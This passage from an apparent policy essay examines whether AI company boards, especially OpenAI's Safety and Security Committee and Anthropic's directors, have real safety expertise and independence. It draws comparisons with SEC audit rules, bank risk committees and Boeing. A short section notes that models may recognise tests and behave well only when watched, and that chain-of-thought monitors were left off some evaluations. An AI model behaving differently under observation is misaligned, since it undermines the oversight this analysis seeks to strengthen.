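| Number of experts | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |

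Kolter's two years of overseeing risk at an AI company should not put him in the last column. If serving on the committee made someone an expert, every member would become one by staying long enough.

The broad definition doesn't produce the largest number here, because few people have a record in both a hazardous industry and AI research. Before Christiano joined, the strict count of alignment researchers was zero. At that time, OpenAI could truthfully say that an AI safety expert chaired its committee, even though nobody on it had made a career of studying loss of control. Whether critics are right that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust lacks AI safety experts also depends on the definition.

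### What an expert can do that other directors cannot

Managers decide what goes into a board presentation. An intelligent director without technical knowledge can question what is in it, but will find it much harder to notice what is missing. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain reported. A director who knew that such monitors exist and can be left off could have asked beforehand which ones would be running.

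An expert can also recognise weak evidence. Suppose managers report that a model refused all 500 dangerous requests it was given. Someone who had done Kolter's research would want to know whether people wrote those requests by hand or a program searched for wording that worked, because a model can pass the first test and fail the second. Managers might also report that a model never tried to deceive its testers. Some models can tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

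This matters more at OpenAI because the terms of its restructuring let the SSC require extra safeguards or halt a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release" (Delaware News, 2025). To use that power, members have to judge that the company's own thresholds are too lax. They may also have to decide without thresholds. Not For Private Gain complained in September 2026 that OpenAI had designated a model called Astra as having critical cyber capabilities before its safety framework specified any safeguards for models at that level.

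The best direct evidence that the committee's questions change anything is Kolter's testimony in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In 2025 he had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a release. Under oath in 2026, he said that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information or data had delayed a model on many other occasions. He also said there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. We also don't know who asked for the data. Having a machine-learning professor as chair probably contributed to the requests, but a careful lawyer could also have made them.

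Finally, an expert can explain the evidence to other directors. Most of the other SSC members could not have produced the test results they vote on, and the full board receives periodic briefings on the same subjects. Without an expert on the board, directors can usually get explanations only from the managers who want the results approved.

### What limits an expert director

The most obvious limit is that Christiano can be outvoted. He has one of probably five votes on the SSC and one of eleven on the Foundation's board. If he thinks a model is too dangerous to release, at least two other committee members have to agree with him. He wrote that other members of the SSC, the board and OpenAI's leadership take the risk seriously, which should help, but it is much easier to take a risk seriously in general than to vote to delay a particular product.

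Dependence on managers for information is probably the more serious problem. Under the arrangements OpenAI announced in 2024, company leaders brief the SSC on safety tests before major releases, and the committee also receives regular reports and meets representatives of the safety and security teams. All of this information comes from the company that the committee oversees. Not For Private Gain could find no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business, although it had hired people to give away money. The SSC's members are part-time. An expert with a few days a month and no staff can examine only a few questions closely and has to rely on what managers report about the rest.

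An expert director may have the advantage of knowing people in the field. Researchers in a small field often talk to each other, and worried staff might find it easier to approach a director who has done similar work. In October 2026 three safety researchers wrote to the SSC and two other bodies, a week after OpenAI had fired them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else", and that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They were a party to the dispute, so their account of the mood at the company should be treated with some caution. If they were right, though, the expert directors lost part of their best source of information.

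Directors may also defer too much to a recognised expert, and stop asking questions because they assume the expert has asked them. One mistaken or overworked person can then cause the whole board to miss something. The board can also wrongly overrule a lone expert. If the expert objects and the managers produce their own experts who disagree, the other directors, who cannot judge the argument, may side with the managers because they see them more often. Having two technical members makes both outcomes somewhat less likely, because they can check each other's reasoning. But if those two disagree, the non-technical directors have to decide between them.

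### How the law defines expertise on other boards

American law already deals with this problem in accounting and banking. Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company, collapsed in accounting scandals in 2001 and 2002, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 407 of the Act required the SEC to make listed companies disclose whether their audit committee, which oversees the accounts, has at least one financial expert. A company may legally go without one, but it has to explain why.

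The SEC's rule, adopted in January 2003, defines the expert by five attributes. The person must:

- understand accounting principles and financial statements;
- be able to assess how those principles apply to estimates, accruals and reserves;
- have prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated statements about as complex as the company's own, or actively supervised people who did;
- understand internal controls over financial reporting; and
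- understand what an audit committee does.

The rule also lists ways of acquiring these attributes, such as working as an accountant or finance chief, supervising one, or having "other relevant experience". The SEC first proposed a stricter definition that put more emphasis on personal experience of preparing or auditing accounts. It widened the definition after companies and others complained that too few people would qualify. As a result, a former chief executive who actively supervised a finance chief can qualify as a financial expert without having prepared or audited accounts.

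The SEC also anticipated that other members might defer to the expert. Under the rule, naming someone as the expert does not reduce the other members' legal duties, so they cannot use deference as an excuse. It also does not add to the expert's own duties, which protects the expert from extra lawsuits.

Mark DeFond, Rebecca Hann and Xuesong Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied whether the wider definition made a difference. They measured how share prices moved over the three days around the appointment of 702 outside directors to audit committees. Prices rose on average when the new member had accounting expertise, but did not react when the member qualified only through other financial experience, such as supervising finance staff. The gains were concentrated in companies whose governance was already fairly strong.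 The results suggest that investors expected accounting expertise to be valuable and other financial experience to add little, though investors can be wrong.

Enron is a warning against expecting too much from expert directors. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired its audit committee, was a professor of accounting and former dean of Stanford's business school, and would have passed almost any test of expertise. A Senate subcommittee still concluded in July 2002 that Enron's directors had seen many signs of questionable practices over several years and had chosen to ignore them.

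The equivalent rule for banks came after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve adopted in 2014 and has since amended, requires bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) with at least $50 billion in assets to have a risk committee of the board. For the largest of them, at least one committee member must have experience in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex financial firms". The committee's chair must be independent. The largest banks must also employ a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the committee and the chief executive, so the committee has a source of information besides the chief executive.

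Silicon Valley Bank's parent company was subject to these rules when the bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that managers had not given the full board adequate information about the bank's risks and that the board had not held them to account. Although the board had the qualified committee and reporting line that the rules required, managers' updates did not properly highlight the bank's shortage of ready cash until November 2022, which was too late.

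Both rules define an expert mainly by work done at a comparable scale, and one such person is enough to satisfy each. AI developers could easily copy this, for example by asking for a director who has tested the dangerous capabilities of models similar to the company's own, but the result might be less meaningful. Accountants share extensive written standards, so two of them will usually agree on whether a set of accounts follows the rules. AI safety researchers have no such standards and disagree about which tests matter, so a director could satisfy the wording of an AI rule and still hold views about risk that half the field would reject.

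### What studies of bank directors found

There are too few AI companies for a statistical study of safety experts on their boards. Banks are the closest substitute with good data. There are many of them, their directors' careers are public, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested them all at about the same time.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, by Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014), contains the result that should worry campaigners most. It measured the share of independent directors at American bank holding companies who had financial expertise, defined broadly to include people who had been executives at banks or other financial firms, finance chiefs elsewhere, professional investors or finance academics. Before the financial crisis, banks with more of these experts took more risk, both on their balance sheets and as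 measured by their share prices. These banks performed slightly better in those years, but much worse once the crisis arrived.

Minton and her colleagues thought the directors had probably understood the risks and backed them because the risks looked profitable for shareholders beforehand. Shareholders keep the gains if a bank's bets pay off, while creditors and the government absorb part of the losses if the bank fails. A director who understands finance and works for the shareholders may therefore support more risk than one who is nervous about things he does not understand. The researchers also checked whether domineering chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, and did not find that this explained the pattern.

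Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at about seventy of the largest listed American bank holding companies. Most of the index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. Part of it covered the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether at least one independent member had banking or finance experience.

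Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average loss on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

These findings are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Minton and her colleagues counted directors who knew about finance. Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured whether someone whose job was to limit risk had enough status to be heard, and an experienced director was only one part of their index. A bank could easily have had a board full of former investment bankers and a junior risk officer whom nobody listened to. Knowledge helps directors achieve whatever goals they have, and before 2007 most bank directors were trying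 to earn more for shareholders.

Other research fits this explanation reasonably well. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis when the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive. *Subprime crisis and board (in-)competence* (Harald Hau and Marcel Thum, 2009) looked at the 29 largest German banks and found smaller losses at those whose supervisory boards had more financial competence. That seems to conflict with the American result. One possible reason is that many of the German directors knew very little to begin with, and adding an expert may help a board more when it has none than when it already has several.

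None of these studies is an experiment, so banks that planned to take more risk may have recruited directors who knew how to do it, and cautious banks may have set up stronger risk departments. Losing money in a crash also differs from losing control of an AI system. Still, the American result is a serious objection to the idea that expertise alone makes a board cautious. A machine-learning researcher who believes his company should reach advanced AI first might use his knowledge to explain why a worrying test result doesn't matter.

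OpenAI's structure addresses part of this problem, at least on paper. The attorneys general required the directors of its business to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions, so an expert on that board is not supposed to weigh shareholders' profits in those decisions. Not for Private Gain raised the concern that money could still influence the committee. The Foundation will receive significant extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which gives the nonprofit itself a reason to prefer speed.

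### Boeing

The best-known attempt to put safety experts on a board by legal agreement was at Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false data from a single sensor. Boeing had told pilots little about the system before the first crash.

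Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, arguing that they had failed to oversee safety. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the main claims against them to go ahead. The shareholders alleged that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss the subject regularly, and had no system for making managers report on it. They alleged that directors heard about safety only when managers chose to raise it. Zurn decided that the case could proceed, but did not rule on whether the directors were liable.

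Under a settlement announced that November, the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety oversight within a year, and to keep at least three directors with such experience. It also agreed to separate the posts of chair and chief executive, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from employees doing safety certification work.

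Boeing had begun to change its board before the settlement. It set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in 2019 and recruited John Richardson, an admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme. In 2021 it added David Joyce, the former head of General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Stayce Harris, a retired Air Force general who had also flown airliners for United. All three were experts under any reasonable version of the broad definition.

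On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel, a door plug, filled an opening where some airlines have an extra exit. The cabin lost pressure at about 16,000 feet and several people had minor injuries, but nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Boeing factory workers had opened the plug to repair rivets and closed it without putting the bolts back, and nobody had recorded the job. In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

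One accident doesn't show that the safety experts made no difference. The crashes came from a dangerous design and from what Boeing told pilots and regulators about it, while the door plug came off because of poor work and missing records in a factory. The new directors might have prevented another design failure that we will never hear about. Joyce and Harris had been on the board for less than three years and Richardson for a little over four, which is not long to change a company with well over 100,000 employees. Directors also don't inspect factory work themselves. Nobody can say whether Boeing's record would have been worse if it had kept its old board.

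The case does show that a board can meet a requirement for safety experience and still fail to keep the company's products safe. The requirement was also worded quite loosely. Candidates needed a background in aerospace, engineering or product safety, so an aerospace executive could qualify without ever having run a safety programme. The SEC's definition of a financial expert is much more demanding.

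The problems in the factory were not especially well hidden, either. The New York Times reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of 89 checks in an FAA audit of 737 MAX production after the accident. Congress had ordered an expert panel after the crashes, and it began work well before the door plug came off. In February 2024, the panel reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other employees over safety culture, and said employees doubted that they could raise concerns without retaliation. Richardson, Joyce and Harris had the experience to understand what missing paperwork on a production line could lead to, but they still needed someone to tell them it was missing.

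## When is a director independent of managers and investors?

A director who understands a warning may still have reasons to ignore it. She may work for the chief executive, own shares that would fall if a release were delayed, or run a company that is waiting for the new model. Campaigners want directors without such ties, but they and the companies define independence differently, so the same board can have four independent directors under one definition and none under another.

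Most of the disagreement is about which of these five tests a director should have to pass. They run from the easiest to the hardest, and a director has to pass all the earlier ones to reach the next:

1. The director has no job at the company and has not had one recently.
2. The director owns no shares in it and receives no pay that depends on the share price.
3. The director does no business with it and has no interest in a rival.
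4. The director has no close social ties to the chief executive.
5. Neither the chief executive nor an investor chose the director.

### Jobs, shares and contracts

Nasdaq, the exchange where Anthropic's shares trade, requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. A director does not count as independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or if a close relative has been one of its executive officers in that period. Receiving more than $120,000 from the company, excluding board fees, in any twelve months of that period also disqualifies a director. The board itself must then decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgement.

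The three-year rule covers only past jobs, so a director who hopes to join the company next year can pass. Such a move is plausible at Anthropic. Kahn reported that one of the trustees who choose its directors left in August 2026 to become the company's chief global affairs officer.

Under Nasdaq's rules, owning shares does not by itself stop a director from counting as independent. The rules exist mainly to protect shareholders from managers, and a director with a lot of shares has the same interest as other shareholders. This is why American companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. But if the worry is that a board will release a dangerous model because delay is expensive, directors' shares are a large part of the problem.

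Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued the co-founders' stakes before the November sale. At the $83 offer price that Zinner gives, each stake was worth about $20 billion. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5 percent, Dario and Daniela Amodei would each lose about $1 billion on paper, or about $200 million after giving away 80 percent of their shares, as they have pledged to do.

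Before its restructuring, OpenAI said that its independent directors held no equity in the company. This was stricter than Nasdaq's definition, under which someone with a billion dollars of Anthropic stock could be independent. But OpenAI's definition didn't cover business dealings, so someone could run a company that competed with OpenAI and still qualify.

Banning directors from owning shares does not remove every financial influence on them, because they can still want the company to be a financial success. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, as saying of the directors who sit on both OpenAI boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

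Nasdaq's rule on business dealings is weak for companies as large as Anthropic. It disqualifies a director who is an executive officer, partner or controlling shareholder of an organisation that trades with the company, if the payments in the current year or any of the past three exceed 5 percent of the recipient's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Five percent of that quarter's revenue alone is $840 million, so a director's company could spend that much on Claude in a year without reaching the limit. Even a very large customer's chief executive would probably pass this test.

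Audit committee members have to meet a stricter standard. They cannot take any consulting or advisory fees from the company, and they cannot be affiliates of it, which can exclude someone who represents a large shareholder. No comparable rule exists for a committee that oversees AI safety.

### Friends of the chief executive

Exchange rules cover relatives but not friends. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim (2009), in *It Pays to Have Friends*, tried to measure the effect of this omission. They studied Fortune 100 companies, the largest in America by revenue, between 1996 and 2005. They counted a director as socially tied to the chief executive if the two had several things in common, such as a university, military service, a home region, an academic discipline, an industry, or a mutual acquaintance.

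By the conventional definition, 87 percent of the boards were independent. When Hwang and Kim also excluded socially tied directors, the figure fell to 62 percent. Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives less, linked pay more closely to results, and were more likely to replace a chief executive who performed badly.

This is fairly good evidence that the conventional definition misses something, but it does not show that the ties themselves made boards lenient. A chief executive with a lot of bargaining power might get both friendly directors and high pay. The measure is also rough, since it can count people as connected because they went to the same university thirty years apart, even if they never met, and can miss close friends who have nothing on the list in common.

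Social ties have benefits too. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argue in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that a chief executive who expects directors to use bad news against him will tell them less of it, so a friendlier board may learn more. Breno Schmidt found some support for this in *Costs and Benefits of Friendly Boards during Mergers and Acquisitions* (2015). Share prices reacted better to takeovers by companies with socially connected boards when the chief executive mainly needed advice, and worse when he mainly needed monitoring.

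The social test is particularly hard to apply in AI safety because the field is small. Paul Christiano left OpenAI's staff long enough ago to pass a three-year rule, but Sam Altman was chief executive for part of his time there. A strict social test would probably disqualify him and many of the other people who best understand how OpenAI works. Few candidates have both deep safety expertise and no personal history with the leading developers.

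### Who chose the director?

A director may also feel loyal to whoever offered the seat. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen called directors co-opted if they had joined the board after the chief executive took office. At large American listed companies from 1996 to 2010, just under half of the board was co-opted on average.

The more co-opted directors a board had, the less likely it was to dismiss the chief executive after poor results. It also paid the chief executive more, without tying the extra pay to performance. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive was a better predictor of how closely a board monitored the chief executive than the share who were independent. Many directors who met the formal definition of independence did not seem to monitor closely.

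Directors count as co-opted if they joined after the chief executive took office, but at AI companies this can include directors the chief executive didn't choose. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors (82 percent) joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, a share far above the study's average. But one of the nine, Bret Taylor, joined under a settlement that the directors who had dismissed Altman also had to accept, so he was hardly Altman's personal choice. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the beginning, so every outside director counts as co-opted, including those elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

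The Trust is meant to solve this problem by having trustees without shares choose most of the directors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It could easily do both, because founders who care about safety would look for trustees who agree with them, and such trustees might find it hard to conclude that the founders had got something wrong.

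### Controlled companies

Nasdaq exempts controlled companies, in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, from most of its rules on independence. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors on its board, and it does not have to leave executives' pay and director nominations to independent directors. It still needs an audit committee of at least three independent members, and its independent directors must still meet without managers.

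The exemption makes sense when a parent company owns most of a subsidiary, because the parent can protect its own interests and has little need of independent directors to watch the managers. The reasoning is much weaker when the controlling shareholders are the managers, because the exemption then removes a check on the people independent directors are supposed to supervise.

Anthropic is close to the second situation, because its co-founders control the general vote. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven co-founders can decide how to vote their Class F share. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, therefore need only two of the other five to keep their own seats and choose the third director elected by the general vote. The co-founders cannot choose the Trust's directors, so they have much less control of the board than the term "controlled company" suggests.

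The S-1 states on its first page that Anthropic is "considered a 'controlled company'" under Nasdaq's requirements, so it may use the exemptions but doesn't have to. Meta is also a controlled company, and most of its board is independent. A company that relies on an exemption has to disclose this in its annual reporting, so shareholders can check whether Anthropic does before they vote at its first annual meeting as a listed company.

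Anthropic would probably meet the rule on an independent majority without any exemption, because four of its six current directors do not work there. The exemptions could matter more for the committees that set pay and nominate directors. They could also matter if another outside director left, leaving three outsiders and two executives. The board would then lose its independent majority if the director who left was one of the Trust's three and Yasmin Razavi, whose firm invested in Anthropic, did not count as independent.

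### Anthropic's seven seats

The number of Anthropic directors who count as independent varies widely across the five tests. The table shows the membership publicly known in early December 2026, with a dash once a director has failed a test.

| Seat | No job | No shares or share-based pay | No dealings or rival interests | No close social ties | Not chosen by the chief executive or an investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
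| Dario Amodei | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| Daniela Amodei | Fails | – | – | – | – |
| Yasmin Razavi | Passes | Fails | – | – | – |
| Reed Hastings | Passes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Passes if the Trust is independent |
| Vas Narasimhan | Passes | Unclear | Doubtful | Unclear | Passes if the Trust is independent |
| Chris Liddell | Passes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Passes if the Trust is independent |
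| Vacant | – | – | – | – | – |
| Directors left, if every doubt favours them | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Directors who clearly pass | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Amodeis fail the employment test because they are executives. Daniela Amodei would fail even if she gave up her job as president, because her brother is an executive officer. According to *Povestea de succes a lui Yasmin Razavi, tânăra născută în Iran* (Ciobanu, 2026), Razavi is the only outside investor on the board since the listing. She passes the employment test but fails the second test because her firm has money in the company.

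That leaves the three directors chosen by the Trust: Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell. The second test is harder to apply to them because it is unclear what shares or options they hold. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares, but that promise does not cover the directors they elect. If Anthropic pays these directors partly in shares, as most technology companies do, all three fail and the board has no independent directors by this standard. Critics of such a strict test can reasonably ask whether a modest award would influence someone as rich as Hastings. It might well matter less to him than his reputation, but a rule that depends on each director's wealth would be difficult to write.

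Narasimhan's independence is the most doubtful on business dealings, because he runs Novartis, one of the world's largest drug companies. A company like that is an obvious customer for AI models, and may also compete with an AI developer that moves into drug research. Whether he passed Nasdaq's version of the test would depend on the size of any payments, while any contract would fail him under the strict version.

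Hastings has older connections through the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, which Anthropic listed when it announced his appointment. Facebook, now Meta, is a rival, and Microsoft is a shareholder in Anthropic. He left both companies' boards years ago, so he would have a conflict now only if he had kept shares in them. Liddell was Microsoft's finance chief for part of Hastings's time on its board, so the two probably know each other. However, the social test concerns ties to the chief executive and does not count friendships between outside directors.

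Public documents cannot establish who is friends with whom. Hastings and Dario Amodei both have Stanford degrees and careers in technology, which arguably makes two matches on Hwang and Kim's list but is not evidence of friendship. Even ignoring share awards, a determined sceptic could exclude Narasimhan for running a likely customer, Hastings for those two matches, and Liddell because the founders helped to choose the first trustees. The count would then go from four to three, two, one and zero. Each exclusion is arguable, so someone who wanted a reassuring number could reject them all and keep the count at four.

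On the more generous count, three of the six directors are independent, which is half the board. If the Trust filled its empty fourth seat with someone who passed every test, independent directors would have a majority of four out of seven. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust were now a majority of its board, but they lost that majority when Jay Kreps resigned the next month. The board has still become more independent over time. From mid-2024 until Hastings joined in May 2025, its members were the two Amodeis, Razavi and Kreps, so at most one of the four could have passed the share test.

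### Conflicts of interest at OpenAI

OpenAI has dealt in different ways with directors' business interests in AI. When Elon Musk left the board in 2018, OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential future conflict, because his car company, Tesla, was becoming more focused on AI. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, resigned in March 2023 because, he said, he was investing in companies that used OpenAI's technology.

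Adam D'Angelo stayed on OpenAI's board although his company, Quora, runs Poe, which gives users access to chatbots from several developers, including OpenAI. This makes Poe both a customer and a competitor of OpenAI. In early November 2023 OpenAI announced a store for customised chatbots, which resembled something Poe already offered, and eleven days later D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman. There is no public evidence that Poe affected his vote, and an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. OpenAI called D'Angelo an independent director, and he met its definition because he held no equity in the company.

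Taylor, who chairs both OpenAI boards, co-founded Sierra, which sells AI customer service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. He has said he steps aside from decisions in which the two companies' interests might conflict. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it had strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy.

Other directors come from suppliers and customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi leads Global Infrastructure Partners, a BlackRock-owned firm that invests in data centres and energy, both of which OpenAI needs in huge quantities. OpenAI cited his knowledge of infrastructure as a reason for appointing him. Nubank and BNY, the banks run by David Vélez and Robin Vince, were using OpenAI's products before the two men joined the boards. Taylor likewise pointed to their experience, which he said would matter "as OpenAI serves more businesses and people around the world", Dina reported.

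Zico Kolter's case is the most awkward for people who want safety experts on boards. He chairs the committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses and has tested a model for OpenAI. OpenAI was open about this, naming Gray Swan in both its announcement of his appointment and the model's safety report. The money involved is probably trivial to OpenAI, but it may not be to a small firm. Kolter's work at Gray Swan also helps make him good at chairing the committee.

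Altman's personal investments have also created conflicts of interest. When OpenAI agreed to license content from the discussion site Reddit in May 2024, he was a large Reddit shareholder. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer led the deal and that its independent directors approved it.

Stepping aside, or recusal, works quite well for a decision like the Reddit contract, which has a clear beginning and end. It is much less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because a new model affects what Sierra can sell, what Poe can offer and how many data centres OpenAI needs. If every director with an interest in the outcome stepped aside, too few might remain to decide. D'Angelo also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, so he votes on releases that could help or hurt his own company.

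These interests can also conflict with one another. A customer usually wants new models sooner, while a competitor might prefer them later. A private interest in delay would be a strange reason to welcome a director, but a campaigner who worries only about reckless releases has more reason to object to customers and suppliers than to competitors.

### Do outside directors do a better job?

Independence is only useful if independent directors can find out what is happening in the company. The effect of independence is hard to study because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may add outsiders to reassure investors, and a simple comparison of companies with more and fewer outsiders would then make the outsiders look responsible for the trouble.

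In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American rules introduced after the Enron scandal, which required listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. Some companies already complied, while others had to bring in outsiders. The researchers used this difference to estimate how additional outside directors affected profits, market value and share returns between 2000 and 2005.

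They then separated companies by how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the business. They judged this by how many financial analysts followed the company, how much the analysts' profit forecasts differed, and how wrong those forecasts were. Companies did better after adding outside directors if information was easy to get, and worse if it was hard to get. The two effects largely cancel out in an average, which may explain why many earlier studies found that independence made little difference.

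An AI developer has features of both groups. Dozens of analysts will follow Anthropic's revenue, and an outside director can learn a lot about its finances from the newspaper, but hardly anyone outside the company can tell whether a new model behaves deceptively during tests. So outside directors may oversee the company's finances well but struggle with the risks that people concerned about safety most want them to oversee. The study did not measure safety, and profits could also fall because outsiders made a company more careful. Still, the mechanism seems likely to apply to safety, because a director who doesn't understand the evidence can delay good decisions as easily as bad ones.

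Making it easier for outside directors to get information is a better response to this than adding insiders to AI companies' boards. Insiders know the most about the models, but they work for the chief executive and may never use what they know to vote against him. Companies could give outside directors full-time staff and outside experts, as Not for Private Gain called for with OpenAI's safety committee. Appointing independent directors who are already experts would also help, although experts often have the ties that the stricter tests forbid.

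### The case for investors on the board

Many people in business would reject the second and fifth tests. Investors can lose a lot of money if managers are careless or dishonest, so they have a reason to read the documents, ask unpleasant questions and replace a bad chief executive. A director with no stake is motivated by a fee, a reputation and a sense of duty. That may be enough for some people, but many independent directors have stayed silent during corporate disasters.

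Josh Lerner's *Venture Capitalists and the Oversight of Private Firms* (1995), a study of 271 young biotechnology companies, provides some evidence that venture capitalists are serious monitors. Lerner reasoned that, if they were, more of them would join a board when it most needed oversight, and he treated a change of chief executive as a sign of that need. Between two rounds of financing, boards added an average of 1.75 venture capitalists if the chief executive had changed and 0.24 if not. The number of other outside directors did not change in the same way. Biotechnology is a useful comparison with AI because it is also highly technical, and investors there seem to have thought it worth the effort to understand.

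An investor director could be valuable at Anthropic for similar reasons. Zinner puts the company's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. If the founders are too optimistic about demand for Claude, a director who stands to lose money has good reason to notice. Some investors would have a different conflict of interest because they also supply the company. Five of the seven technology companies that bought Anthropic shares in the private sale already sold it chips or computing capacity, although their Class N shares give them no part in choosing directors.

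The reply is that investors monitor the risks to their investment, but an AI accident could do most of its harm to other people. Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering releasing a model. The release has a 99 percent chance of adding $5 billion to the company's value and a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that destroys the company and does $1 trillion of damage to everyone else. The expected gain for shareholders is $3.95 billion ($4.95 billion minus $1 billion), while the expected loss for everyone else is $10 billion, leaving aside the model's value to its users. An investor director who looked only at the return would therefore vote for the release.

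Lawsuits would not close the gap, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, and its shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Investors would suffer in a large enough catastrophe like anyone else, but they have no more reason than other people to prevent it, and they have a financial reason to risk it.

A large pension fund is in a different position because it owns shares in thousands of companies, so a $1 trillion accident at one of them would hurt the rest of its portfolio. In theory, it should oppose the release in the example. In shareholder votes at Amazon and Alphabet, however, most outside investors declined to support even mild proposals on AI oversight. Venture capital firms like Spark hold far fewer investments and get much of their return from a few big successes. Razavi is therefore well placed to question how Anthropic spends its money, but her firm would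 bear only a tiny part of the losses if an unsafe model hurt people outside the company.

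## Should the chief executive be kept out of safety oversight?

An investor director may gain from a fast release, but the chief executive has usually chosen the date and promised the product to customers. OpenAI's Sam Altman also holds personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with the company, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. Such interests are good reasons to keep chief executives out of decisions about whether a model is safe enough. But chief executives also know more about their companies than any outside director, and their staff prepare most of what those directors read. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with Altman as a member and has worked without him since that September.

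### The committee's first two versions

OpenAI's board created the SSC on 28 May 2024, just after the company began training its next major model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine original members worked for the company they were reviewing, and Altman was the boss of the other five. Paul Nakasone became the tenth member when he joined the board in June.

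This first committee could only advise. It had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board. Altman sat on both, so he could help write the recommendations and then vote on them. Including managers made some sense for a review of procedures, because the heads of the safety teams knew where the weak points were and would have to make any changes work. But a committee that includes managers is poorly suited to finding out whether managers have made a mistake.

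The committee, which still included Altman, the chief executive, recommended among other things that it become independent. The board accepted this, and in September 2024 OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter would chair the committee and that D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman would stay on. Altman, Taylor and the five employees were no longer members. The new committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns, and it would approve the framework of criteria that models had to meet before launch. The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI had not published two years later.

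### What the attorneys general required

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Attorneys General Bonta of California and Jennings of Delaware turned much of this arrangement into formal commitments. Bonta signed a memorandum with OpenAI setting out his terms (California Attorney General, 2025). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises Jennings's terms, which are very similar. Both sets of terms kept the committee at the OpenAI Foundation instead of moving it to the Group.

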